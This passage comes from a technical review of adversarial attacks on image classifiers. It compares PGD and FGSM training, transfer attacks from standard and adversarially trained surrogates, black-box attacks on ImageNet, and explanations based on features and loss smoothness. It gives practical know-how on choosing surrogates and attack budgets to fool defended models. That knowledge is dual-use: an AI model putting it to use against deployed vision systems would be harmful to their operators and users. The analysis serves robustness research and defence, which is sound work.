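On these older networks, examples from a standard surrogate reduced the wide standard network's accuracy to zero but lowered the wide PGD-trained network's by only 1.3 points. The white-box attack lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 37.3 points. So for at least 36% of the test images, an adversarial example existed within the budget, but the attack on the standard surrogate failed to find one. PGD training had removed many adversarial examples, and the rest lay in directions that a standard network's gradients seldom pointed to.

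FGSM training gave partial protection against standard surrogates and none against white-box PGD. The wide FGSM-trained network misclassified every PGD example from an FGSM-trained copy of itself, but it correctly classified 92.2% of the copy's FGSM examples, compared with 90.3% of clean images. Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking and explain that FGSM produces such a narrow set of perturbations that a network can overfit to them.

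Attacks from FGSM-trained surrogates were no more effective against PGD-trained targets than attacks from standard surrogates. Only attacks from PGD-trained surrogates substantially reduced the targets' accuracy, and they were still much weaker than the white-box attack.

Mądry and colleagues also conclude that larger networks are less exposed to transfer, since accuracy on transferred examples was 64.2% between wide PGD-trained networks and 57.7% between simple ones. Most of that difference comes from the wide networks' higher clean accuracy. Transferred examples lowered accuracy by 23.1 points for the wide target and 21.7 for the simple target, a little over a quarter of the clean accuracy in both cases. With standard training, attacks transferred more between the wide networks than between the simple ones. Although the table is good evidence for the effect of PGD training, it is therefore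 weak evidence that size by itself makes two networks fail differently.

### White-box robustness today

White-box accuracy has risen a great deal since 2017, when the wide PGD-trained network kept 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. The usual yardstick is now RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports these top results:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on clean images |
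|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from extra training images made by diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists 55.27% accuracy on attacked images for a PGD-trained WideResNet without such images. A similar network reached 63.35% with a million of them and 67.31% with 20 million, although it also trained for longer. The paper's own method adds a training term that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model. A vision transformer trained this way with 50 million generated images reached 72.03% on attacked images and 95.13% on clean ones.

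On ImageNet, even a short training attack can give real robustness. The four models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) were all trained with only three PGD steps. The best, a large transformer called Swin-L, kept 63.9% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so it would probably have found many more errors than PGD if the model's gradients had been badly masked.

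### An example with one strong and many weak features

A small example shows why PGD training might change which features a model uses and how that could affect transfer. Each input has 101 independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, and the labels $y = \pm 1$ are equally common. The first feature has mean $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, and the remaining 100 have means of $\pm 0.1$. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2.

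Let $\mu$ be the list of means for the class $y = +1$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ has an average margin of $w^\top\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\|w\|_2$, and the best attack lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Its accuracy under attack is therefore

$$A(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$.

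Without an attacker, the best weights equal the means, which are 1 for the strong feature and 0.1 for each weak one. The average margin is $1 + 100 \times 0.01 = 2$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, which gives an accuracy of $\Phi(1.41) = 92.1\%$. The weights add up to 11, so the attack lowers the average margin by $0.2 \times 11 = 2.2$, to $-0.2$. Accuracy falls to 44.4%, which is worse than guessing.

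For the best robust classifier, note that with non-negative weights the numerator equals $\sum_i w_i(\mu_i - \varepsilon)$. The ratio is largest when

$$w_i \propto \max(\mu_i - \varepsilon,\; 0)$$

The strong feature keeps a positive weight because the attacker can only reduce its mean to $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The weak features get zero weight because the attacker can shift each by twice its mean. The classifier now depends only on the strong feature, so its clean accuracy is $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$ and its accuracy under attack is $\Phi(0.8) = 78.8\%$.

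Dropping the weak features moves the boundary. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an input's distance from a linear boundary is its margin divided by $\|w\|_1$. The average distance is $2/11 \approx 0.18$ for the standard classifier, which is just under the budget. For the robust classifier it is 1, which is five times the budget.

Any two robust models trained on enough of this data would keep only the strong feature, so they would be the same classifier. Every adversarial example for one would then work on the other, although robust training would make such examples rarer.

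The next table shows how each classifier fares when the attacker uses each type of surrogate.

| Target | Clean inputs | Attack from the standard model | Attack from the robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 44.4% | 89.8% |
| Robust | 84.1% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

The top row resembles the CIFAR-10 results, where PGD-trained surrogates were poor at attacking standard networks. In the example's bottom row, a standard surrogate attacks the robust model exactly as well as a robust surrogate does, whereas the standard CIFAR-10 surrogates barely affected the PGD-trained networks.

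This is because each feature in the example has its own coordinate, and an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker move every coordinate by the full 0.2. An attack aimed mainly at the weak features therefore also moves the strong one as far as possible. But in an image, each pixel contributes to many features, so the change that most damages the fragile features may do little to the robust ones, or even strengthen them.

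The example behaves a little more like a network if the budget limits the perturbation's ℓ2 length instead. The attacker then must divide the budget among the features, and a gradient step on the standard model moves the strong feature by only 71% of the budget, or 32% if there were 900 weak features instead of 100. The example also can't show the difference between FGSM and PGD training, because FGSM finds the exact inner maximum for a linear model.

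### Black-box attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models

The 2017 experiments used a simple transfer attack, and researchers have since designed much stronger ones. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested whether these could defeat adversarial training on ImageNet. It ran nine transfer attacks and four query-based attacks on 5,000 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The transfer attacks all used a standard WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. The first two targets were a standard ResNet-50 and a PGD-trained ResNet-50 from 2020.

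The table shows the success rates for six of the attacks, with Swin-L added as a much stronger target. An attack succeeded if the perturbation changed the target's prediction.

| Attack | How it works | Standard ResNet-50 | PGD-trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Iterative FGSM with momentum | 57.8% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| TI-FGSM | Smooths the gradient so that small shifts of the image matter less | 43.6% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
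| GHOST | Randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections at each step | 64.5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| BASES | Uses queries to reweight ten standard surrogates | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | Trains a perturbation generator on surrogates, then tunes it with queries | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square | Tries random square patches, with no surrogate | over 40% | 16.1% | 8.7% |

Each of the nine transfer attacks succeeded against the PGD-trained ResNet-50 only about 1% to 3% of the time. Giving the attacks more computation hardly helped. With four times the budget, TREMBA's success rate rose from 3.6% to 5.2%, and BASES's did not rise.

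These rates are low because the PGD-trained network has fewer adversarial examples and because attacks from the surrogate find a much smaller share of them. AutoAttack with white-box access succeeded on only 43.8% of the images. For MI-FGSM, the normalised transfer rate is $1.5/43.8 \approx 0.03$, compared with about 0.58 on the standard network if a white-box attack on that network almost always succeeds. The drop therefore comes much more from the lack of shared weaknesses than from the target's overall robustness. The rate of 0.03 is also close to the normalised rate in the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment.

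Square, which doesn't use a surrogate, was the most successful black-box attack on both defended networks. It sends the target up to 1,000 queries per image and keeps the changes that lower the target's confidence in its answer. An attacker who can make that many queries is better off searching the target directly than relying on a standard surrogate. Square still found far fewer adversarial examples than AutoAttack, so there is no sign that masked gradients inflated the white-box robustness figures.

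Higher white-box robustness generally went with lower black-box success, but Djilani and colleagues found an exception in a defence that combines an adversarially trained network with a standard one to recover clean accuracy. AutoAttack succeeded on it slightly less often than on Swin-L (25.5% against 26.0%), but the black-box attacks BASES (4.8% against 1.3%) and MI-FGSM (2.0% against 0.6%) succeeded more often. The standard network probably brings back some of the weaknesses that the attacker's standard surrogates share.

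The results changed when the attacker used a robust surrogate. Djilani and colleagues compared a standard and an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2 as surrogates. Switching to the robust surrogate raised the success rate of MI-FGSM against Swin-L from 0.5% to 8.9%, but lowered it against the standard ResNet-50 from 51.6% to 16.0%. With a robust WideResNet and a smaller Swin model added to its surrogates, BASES reached 12.6% against Swin-L, about half of AutoAttack's rate.

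They recommend that attackers use a surrogate about as robust as the target. Gradient measurements on 1,000 images support this advice, since robust targets' gradients aligned better with those of robust surrogates, even between very different architectures.

The LGV attack first retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate to collect a varied set of weights. When Djilani and colleagues started from the robust WideResNet, this retraining reduced its robust accuracy to zero. LGV's success rate against Swin-L then rose only from 1.1% to 1.6%, though the attack still misled the standard ResNet-50 81% of the time. The attacker evidently benefits from a surrogate that is still robust at the time of the attack, and starting from an adversarially trained model is not enough.

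### Limits of the trained budget

PGD training lowers the loss only for the perturbations that the training attack may use. In the Gaussian example, ℓ∞ training makes the classifier weaker against an ℓ2 attack. A perturbation of length 1 leaves the standard classifier with 66.1% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one with 50%.

Real networks gain some ℓ2 robustness from ℓ∞ training, but the gain varies. Huang and colleagues tested an ImageNet ConvNeXt-B trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 49.4% under ℓ∞ attacks at that budget and only 40.0% under ℓ2 attacks of length 2, even though an ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1. A vision transformer trained at the same ℓ∞ budget did slightly better under the ℓ2 attack than under the ℓ∞ one. On CIFAR-10, using a larger WideResNet and more generated images raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 67.3% to 70.7% but left accuracy at an ℓ2 budget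 of 0.5 at about 70%. The leader on RobustBench's separate ℓ2 track reaches 87.28% at that ℓ2 budget.

Attacks that change a few pixels by any amount are even more damaging. In tests reported in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), PGD training against small changes to every pixel gave almost no protection against them. When the attacker could change 50 pixels, a thousandth of the image, the PGD-trained ResNet-50 kept only about 8% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a standard ResNet-50.

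A larger ℓ∞ budget also weakens the defence, though attacks from standard surrogates improve slowly. Djilani and colleagues found that MI-FGSM's success rate against the PGD-trained ResNet-50 rose from 1.5% at 4/255 to 3.5% at 8/255 and 10.5% at 16/255. TREMBA reached 32.7% at 16/255. Some accuracy loss is unavoidable as budgets grow. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could recover the label.

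Robust classifiers can disagree about images well outside the budget, even ones that people recognise. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each classified differently by two robust ImageNet models. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each model agreed with the people about half the time. The average had to be close to 50% because the two models disagreed on every picture, but no model did clearly better than the rest. On pictures generated to make other models disagree, 17 further robust models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Because the pictures were selected for disagreement, these figures are weak evidence of how often robust models differ on ordinary photographs.

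PGD training usually lowers clean accuracy as well. The Gaussian classifier lost eight points because the weak features it dropped were useful. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with standard models of the same or a similar architecture and found average losses of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet at the ℓ∞ budgets above. The average loss on CIFAR-100 was 17.5 points, or 14.0 among exact architecture matches. The losses have shrunk in recent years, but the most robust ImageNet model is still 12.2 points less accurate on clean images than the best standard model.

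Many errors also remain within the perturbation budget. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, so perturbations of at most 8/255 change its answer from right to wrong on about 18% of the test images. For the best ImageNet model, the share is about 17% at 4/255.

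## Attacks computed on adversarially trained surrogates

Attackers can use adversarially trained models as surrogates, either downloading them from RobustBench or training their own. Djilani and colleagues found these much more effective than standard surrogates against a defended target, but the size of the threat depends heavily on the perturbation budget.

### Four pairings at a budget of 16/255

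Awad and colleagues prepared a standard and an adversarially trained version of each of 36 network designs, a mix of convolutional networks and vision transformers. They chose four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, and used both versions of each.

Their attack, called momentum integrated gradient (MIG), does not rely on the gradient at the image alone. It averages the gradients at $s = 20$ copies of the image, which range from nearly black to full brightness, and weights each pixel by its value:

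$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx x_i \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} \frac{\partial f\big(\tfrac{k}{s}\,x\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The attack then takes sign steps with momentum. The table gives average target accuracy on examples perturbed within a budget of 16/255. The clean accuracies are averages over the eight targets of each kind.

| Surrogate | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
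|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 | 80% |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58% |

Awad and colleagues stress that attacks computed on robust surrogates left robust targets with lower accuracy than standard targets, and infer that adversarial training gives models a shared weakness. However, their 2,000 test images included those that the targets already misclassified, and the robust targets' accuracy was 14 points lower before the attacks. The attacks lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target by about the same number of points. Comparing surrogates avoids this problem because the targets stay the same. Switching from a standard to a robust surrogate roughly tripled the damage to robust targets in all 32 pairs.

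Awad and colleagues trained their 36 models with a perturbation budget of only 2/255, an eighth of the attack's 16/255. They used free adversarial training, which approximates PGD training with less compute by reusing each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. Under 20 steps of white-box PGD, the models kept between 20% and 41% accuracy at 2/255 and between 3% and 13% at 5/255, so a white-box attack at 16/255 would probably have misled them almost every time. The experiment therefore shows that standard surrogates remain poor at attacking robust models even far outside the training budget, where the models have hardly any white-box robustness left. It does not show that transferred examples defeat adversarial training within that budget.

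Against standard targets, the robust surrogate lowered accuracy more than the standard one in 27 of the 32 pairs. Most of the exceptions involved closely related architectures. For example, attacks computed on a standard DenseNet-121 reduced a standard DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, while those computed on the robust DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%. An attacker who knows the target's architecture and expects a standard model may be better off with a standard surrogate from the same family.

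Between robust models, design still mattered, but less. Attacks computed on robust convolutional surrogates reduced robust convolutional targets to 9.0% accuracy on average, but reduced a robust vision transformer, ViT-Base, only to between 17% and 22%. Attacks computed on a small robust transformer reduced ViT-Base to 6.9%.

Awad and colleagues attribute the strength of robust surrogates to the features they use. For a photograph of an ostrich, integrated gradients highlighted the head, body and legs in a robust DenseNet-121, but feather texture and patches of background in the standard version. Perturbing an animal's shape should affect many models, since they all need it to recognise the animal. A few attribution maps illustrate this idea well but cannot establish it.

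### Four robust classifiers at 4/255

Besides the small budget and the filter for clean errors, Wang, Zheng and colleagues use two further controls to avoid overstating how much two models have in common:

- **Targeted attacks:** general damage to an image is unlikely to produce one chosen wrong answer.
- **Mismatched robustness:** the surrogate and target share a design, but only one of them is robust.

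They applied these controls to standard and robust versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, using 500 images and 10 steps of PGD. The next table covers the four robust classifiers at 4/255, with normalised transfer rates in brackets.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2%, white-box | 1.4% (0.10) | 8.4% (0.20) | 3.6% (0.11) |
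| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% (0.21) | 14.2%, white-box | 7.4% (0.18) | 5.0% (0.15) |
| ViT-B | 7.4% (0.23) | 1.6% (0.11) | 42.0%, white-box | 5.4% (0.17) |
| Swin-B | 7.0% (0.22) | 2.2% (0.15) | 13.6% (0.32) | 32.4%, white-box |

Attacks computed on a robust surrogate transfer successfully 5.8% of the time on average. Using only images that all the models classify correctly probably lowers this figure a little, because it favours easy images far from any boundary.

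The normalised rates give a different impression. Swin-B's examples misled ViT-B on 13.6% of images, and the white-box attack on ViT-B succeeded on 42.0%, so

$$\frac{13.6}{42.0} \approx 0.32$$

An attacker without access to ViT-B did about a third as well as one who had its parameters. The normalised rate averages 0.18 over all twelve pairs. A stronger white-box attack than 10-step PGD would find more adversarial examples, which would lower these rates somewhat.

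Attacks transferred poorly between a standard and a robust ResNet-50, despite their shared architecture. Attacks computed on the standard network fooled the robust one on 0.4% of images (two out of 500), a normalised rate of 0.01. Attacks computed on the robust network fooled the standard one on 5.6% of images, although a white-box attack on the standard network always succeeded. The robust ResNet-50 shared more weaknesses with robust transformers than with the standard ResNet-50.

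These results also rule out the possibility that the transfer rates between robust models arise simply because the vulnerable images lie so close to the decision boundary that almost any perturbation would push them across. If that were true, examples from the standard ResNet-50 should have worked too.

It is less clear that robust models share more of their weaknesses than standard models do. They appear to share far more under plain PGD, because examples from the standard ResNet-50 misled the other three standard models only 2.8% of the time at 4/255. But plain PGD is a weak transfer attack between standard models. OPS, which is designed for transfer and varies the input during the search, misled the same three models 14.3% of the time. White-box attacks on standard models nearly always succeed, so the normalised rate is also about 0.14.

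Among robust models, OPS had an average success rate of 5.9%, no better than PGD. Dividing its transfer rates by the white-box PGD rates gives an average of about 0.17, only slightly above the figure for standard models. Adversarial training may therefore mainly make shared weaknesses easier to find, since an ordinary attack on a robust surrogate finds them without the refinements that standard surrogates need.

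### Sensitivity maps

Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for the source of this overlap with what they call adversarial sensitivity maps. For a classifier, the map comes from the gradient $g$ of the loss at a clean image. Each colour value of each pixel gets one of three labels:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |g_i| \le \tau \\ \mathrm{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i| > \tau \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is $10^{-5}$. A label of 0 means that changing the value slightly has almost no effect on the loss. The other labels show whether raising the value would increase or decrease the loss.

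Two models' maps are compared by their cosine similarity. If the maps have $n_1$ and $n_2$ non-zero labels, with the same sign in $a$ places and opposite signs in $d$ places, the similarity is

$$\frac{a - d}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

Suppose each map marks 1,000 values as sensitive and 400 of these coincide. If the signs agree at 300 and differ at 100, the similarity is $(300 - 100)/1000 = 0.2$. If the signs agreed at only half of the shared places, the similarity would be zero, even for two models that were sensitive in exactly the same places. A positive score therefore means that the models are sensitive to similar changes, which a transfer attack relies on.

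Across 100 images, the similarity was close to zero between standard models and between standard and robust models. It was positive for every pair of robust models, and these pairs also had higher normalised transfer rates. The standard models' maps looked like scattered noise, while the robust models' maps concentrated on the object in the image.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues use the maps to explain why attacks transfer more often from robust surrogates to standard targets than in the other direction. Perturbations computed on a standard surrogate are spread over many pixels that a robust target is not sensitive to, whereas those computed on a robust surrogate are concentrated in fewer places, where standard models are often sensitive too.

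This explanation is plausible, but the maps are not independent evidence for it because they are a coarse version of gradient alignment, which already predicts normalised transfer rates among standard models. The comparison also covers only eight classifiers. A stronger test would be to train a robust model to have a different map and then check whether transfer falls.

### How the budget and the surrogate change the verdict

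The same classifiers look much more exposed at 16/255. The table gives average transfer success rates from Wang, Zheng and colleagues.

| Surrogate and targets | Attack | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 on standard models | PGD | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Standard ResNet-50 on standard models | OPS | 14.3% | 71.9% |
| Robust models on robust models | PGD | 5.8% | 37.2% |
| Robust models on robust models | OPS | 5.9% | 48.5% |
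| Robust Swin-B on standard models | PGD | not reported | 78.5% |

Among robust models, the larger budget raised PGD's success rate more than sixfold. The average normalised rate also rose, from 0.18 to about 0.43, with white-box rates now between 63.0% and 95.2%. This fits the overshoot calculation for undefended models. OPS also outperformed PGD at this budget, so attack design matters again.

Plain PGD against standard targets averaged 6.2% with one surrogate and 78.5% with the other. The two averages cover slightly different sets of targets, but the gap is just as large on the three they share. Adversarial training may not explain the whole gap, because the surrogates also differ in design. A fairer comparison would include PGD examples computed on a standard Swin-B.

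Wang, Zheng and colleagues see the 78.5% as a warning that a large budget can damage images enough to mislead any model. Perturbation size alone cannot explain the result, since PGD on the standard ResNet-50 had the same budget and rarely misled these targets. The robust model's perturbations must have a more harmful pattern. They may still damage the visible content, in which case the standard targets would fail without sharing any hidden weakness with the surrogate.

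A robust surrogate is not always the better choice against standard targets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested nine attacks on 181 models at smaller budgets, with robust models from RobustBench. The table gives the average increase in the target's error rate over the paper's no-attack baseline, in percentage points. The robust surrogate is the one with median robustness in each collection.

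| Dataset and budget | Target | Standard surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Standard | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Robust | 1.7 | 4.2 |

At these budgets, attackers did best when the surrogate and target were either both standard or both robust. With the strongest attack, a robust surrogate raised the error rate of robust models by 17.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.1 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks, which used only standard surrogates, greatly underestimated transfer attacks on defended models. The relative increase is large, but the ImageNet figures are still close to the low rates that Wang, Zheng and colleagues found.

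Adding more standard surrogates does not close the gap. In the review of transfer attacks by Wang, Ge and colleagues, an attack computed on four standard networks at once misled the adversarially trained target 43.4% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 40% for attacks computed on one network. Most of that 40% is probably clean errors.

Fenaux and colleagues also found that a robust surrogate's exact level of robustness hardly predicted how well it attacked other robust models. Across ten CIFAR-10 models picked from throughout the RobustBench ranking, the correlation between white-box robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. This result does not rule out an effect of the training budget, because the models on that leaderboard were all built for the same budget of 8/255 and their scores differ largely because of their designs and training data.

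If attackers do best with a matching surrogate, a defender might gain by hiding whether the model is robust. Fenaux and colleagues analysed this choice as a game. For their VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet, the target's error rates were:

| | Standard target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Robust surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who always deploys the robust model faces a robust surrogate and an error rate of 36.41%. Suppose that the defender instead secretly deploys the standard model with probability $p$. The best $p$ makes both surrogates equally effective:

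$$58.16\,p + 30.01\,(1-p) = 34.84\,p + 36.41\,(1-p)$$

This gives $p \approx 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy therefore lowers the defender's error rate by only 0.34 percentage points, and the largest reduction for any attack and dataset was 1.04 points. To get this reduction, the defender has to use an undefended model about a fifth of the time, which would be a poor choice if an attacker could send queries or obtain the parameters.

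### Slightly robust surrogates

Attackers can also choose how robust their surrogate is. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) tested ResNet-50 networks that were PGD-trained with different ℓ2 budgets, and found that slightly robust networks were the best surrogates for attacking standard models. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by only about a fifteenth of one brightness step.

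For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the targeted attack ran for 300 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 to induce a randomly chosen wrong class. The table shows how often four standard target models predicted that class. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

| Surrogate's training budget (ℓ2) | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard model) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
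| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

To produce these results, slightly robust surrogates must change images in ways that push other models toward the same class, because general damage to the image would rarely produce the one chosen class out of a thousand.

The best training budget was about 0.1 for convolutional targets and higher for transformers, but it also depended on the attack's loss. The table's figures come from an attack that raises the chosen class's raw score. When Springer and colleagues used cross-entropy loss instead, the surrogate trained at 1 beat the one trained at 0.1 on six of eight convolutional targets.

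Adversarial examples from standard surrogates did not transfer to targets that were adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and success against these targets kept rising as the surrogate became more robust. So although a slightly robust surrogate is best for attacking standard models, a more robust one is better for attacking robust models.

*Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes slightly robust surrogates as an accepted way to make targeted examples transfer. It used a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 to attack a standard Swin transformer. An existing attack succeeded 23.2% of the time, and the paper's modified version 41.6%.

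Awad and colleagues trained their models with too large a budget for them to count as slightly robust in this sense. Their ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 3.0, thirty times the best budget for convolutional targets. The two norms are not interchangeable, but the larger budget may help explain why their robust surrogates did only moderately better than standard ones against standard targets.

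### The explanation from features

Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to the features that networks learn. Standard networks rely on many fragile features, which differ from one network to the next. Slight adversarial training removes the most fragile ones and leaves features that other networks also use. Stronger training also removes features that standard networks still depend on, just as training dropped every weak feature in the Gaussian example. Attacks computed on the surrogate then stop targeting those features.

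To test this, they compared the networks' representations, meaning the outputs of the last layer before classification. They perturbed a starting photograph until the surrogate represented it much like an unrelated target photograph, then checked whether another network also represented the two alike. They used 990 starting photographs and 10 targets.

The average cosine similarity with VGG-16 was 0.33 for a standard surrogate, 0.53 for one trained at a budget of 0.1, and 0.33 for one trained at 5. Similarity also rose and then fell for vision transformers and CLIP, peaking at somewhat larger training budgets. It was highest at budgets close to those that gave the most successful targeted attacks.

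This is good evidence that attacks computed on slightly robust surrogates alter many features in other networks at once, but it does not show why. A surrogate with a smoother loss might produce the same result because the attack runs more reliably on it.

### The explanation from smoothness

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, base their account on gradient similarity and smoothness. Gradient similarity is the same cosine as the gradient alignment of Demontis and colleagues. The measure of smoothness is $\sigma$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. When $\sigma$ is small, the gradient changes little as the image changes.

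Adversarial training makes the loss smoother. Near a well-learned image the loss is close to a minimum, so its gradient is almost zero and the second-order term dominates:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta) - L(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2$$

Training against the worst perturbation therefore penalises $\sigma$, and the penalty grows with the square of the training budget. This argument applies only when training solves the inner maximization, so it does not cover networks that lower their FGSM loss through gradient masking.

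In their measurements, even a small training budget made the loss much smoother, while gradient similarity to other models fell slowly. Larger budgets made the loss only slightly smoother, but similarity kept falling. Transfer should therefore rise and then decline as the budget grows, as it did in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

They suggest that similarity falls because adversarial examples are unlike natural images, so the surrogate learns from a different distribution than the target. Other changes to the training data had a similar effect. Heavy use of CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, cut the rate of transfer to a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 19.5% at a perturbation size of 8/255. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, lowered the rate to 47.5% in its mildest form. It made the loss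 smoother, but not enough to make up for gradients that matched the target's less closely.

When the attack's budget increased from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation between smoothness and transfer rose from 0.54 to 0.75 for the same ResNet-50 target, while the correlation between gradient similarity and transfer fell from 0.91 to 0.76. With a small budget, transfer depends mainly on the attack's initial direction, but with a larger one the surrogate's gradient must also remain useful as the input moves further from the original.

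A simple model shows how this can reverse the ranking of surrogates. Suppose that each unit of perturbation raises the target's loss by $S$, but only over a distance $\ell$, after which the attack climbs bumps that exist only in the surrogate. With a budget of $\varepsilon$, the total gain is

$$S \cdot \min(\varepsilon, \ell)$$

Suppose a standard surrogate has $S = 0.2$ and $\ell = 4$, and a robust one has $S = 0.1$ and $\ell = 16$. At a budget of 4, the attack gains 0.8 with the standard surrogate and 0.4 with the robust one. Raising the budget to 16 leaves the gain with the standard surrogate at 0.8 but increases the gain with the robust one to 1.6.

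The numbers are invented, but the same reversal appears in experiments. Fenaux and colleagues found that robust surrogates were much worse than standard ones against standard ImageNet targets at a budget of 4/255. Awad and colleagues found that they were better against such targets at 16/255. The two studies also used different models and attacks, so the budget may not be the only reason the results differ.

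### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

If smoothness is what improves transfer, other ways of smoothing a surrogate should improve it too. Zhang and colleagues tried several that use no adversarial examples. In their CIFAR-10 test against a ResNet-50 at 8/255, attacks computed on the standard surrogate succeeded 79.9% of the time, and those computed on the adversarially trained one succeeded 87.8% of the time. Penalising the size of the surrogate's input gradient raised the rate to 96.0%, and sharpness-aware minimization raised it to 97.5%.

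The gradient penalty does not cleanly separate the two explanations, because it may change a model's features as well as its smoothness. A model with small input gradients cannot depend much on fragile features. Sharpness-aware minimization is more informative, since it acts on the parameters rather than directly on the input. It smoothed the loss less than the gradient penalty did, but attacks computed on its surrogates generally transferred better on CIFAR-10, apparently because it also increased gradient similarity. On ImageNette, the gradient penalty was generally better. Neither smoothness nor gradient similarity alone is therefore enough to rank surrogates.

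In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon found evidence against the feature account while studying why attacks transfer better from surrogates whose training stops early. Some researchers had proposed that this happens because networks learn robust features before non-robust ones. Gubri and colleagues tested the idea on two altered versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. If the explanation were right, transfer from a surrogate trained on the non-robust version should keep improving as the surrogate learns more of those features. Instead, transfer peaked partway through training on both datasets and then declined.

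The peaks came just after scheduled cuts in the learning rate, when the loss became flatter with respect to the parameters. Gubri and colleagues then trained surrogates to stay in flat regions, which improved transfer by up to 47 percentage points over early stopping. They note that adversarial training also produces flatter models, so slight robustness might help transfer for the same reason. Their experiments concern early stopping and do not test this directly.

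The two accounts are compatible, since removing fragile features is one way to make a loss smoother. The smoothness account better explains why the attack's budget matters and why methods that don't use adversarial examples can improve transfer even more. The feature account explains more directly why other networks give the wrong answer the attacker chose.

Both also fit the results for robust targets. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, gradient similarity to an adversarially trained VGG-16 was 0.131 for a standard surrogate and 0.178 for an adversarially trained one. This difference had a large effect on attacks. Against a VGG-16 trained with a budget of 0.05, attacks from a standard surrogate succeeded 22.5% of the time, and attacks from a surrogate trained the same way as the target succeeded 69.6% of the time.

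### Purifiers and robust image encoders

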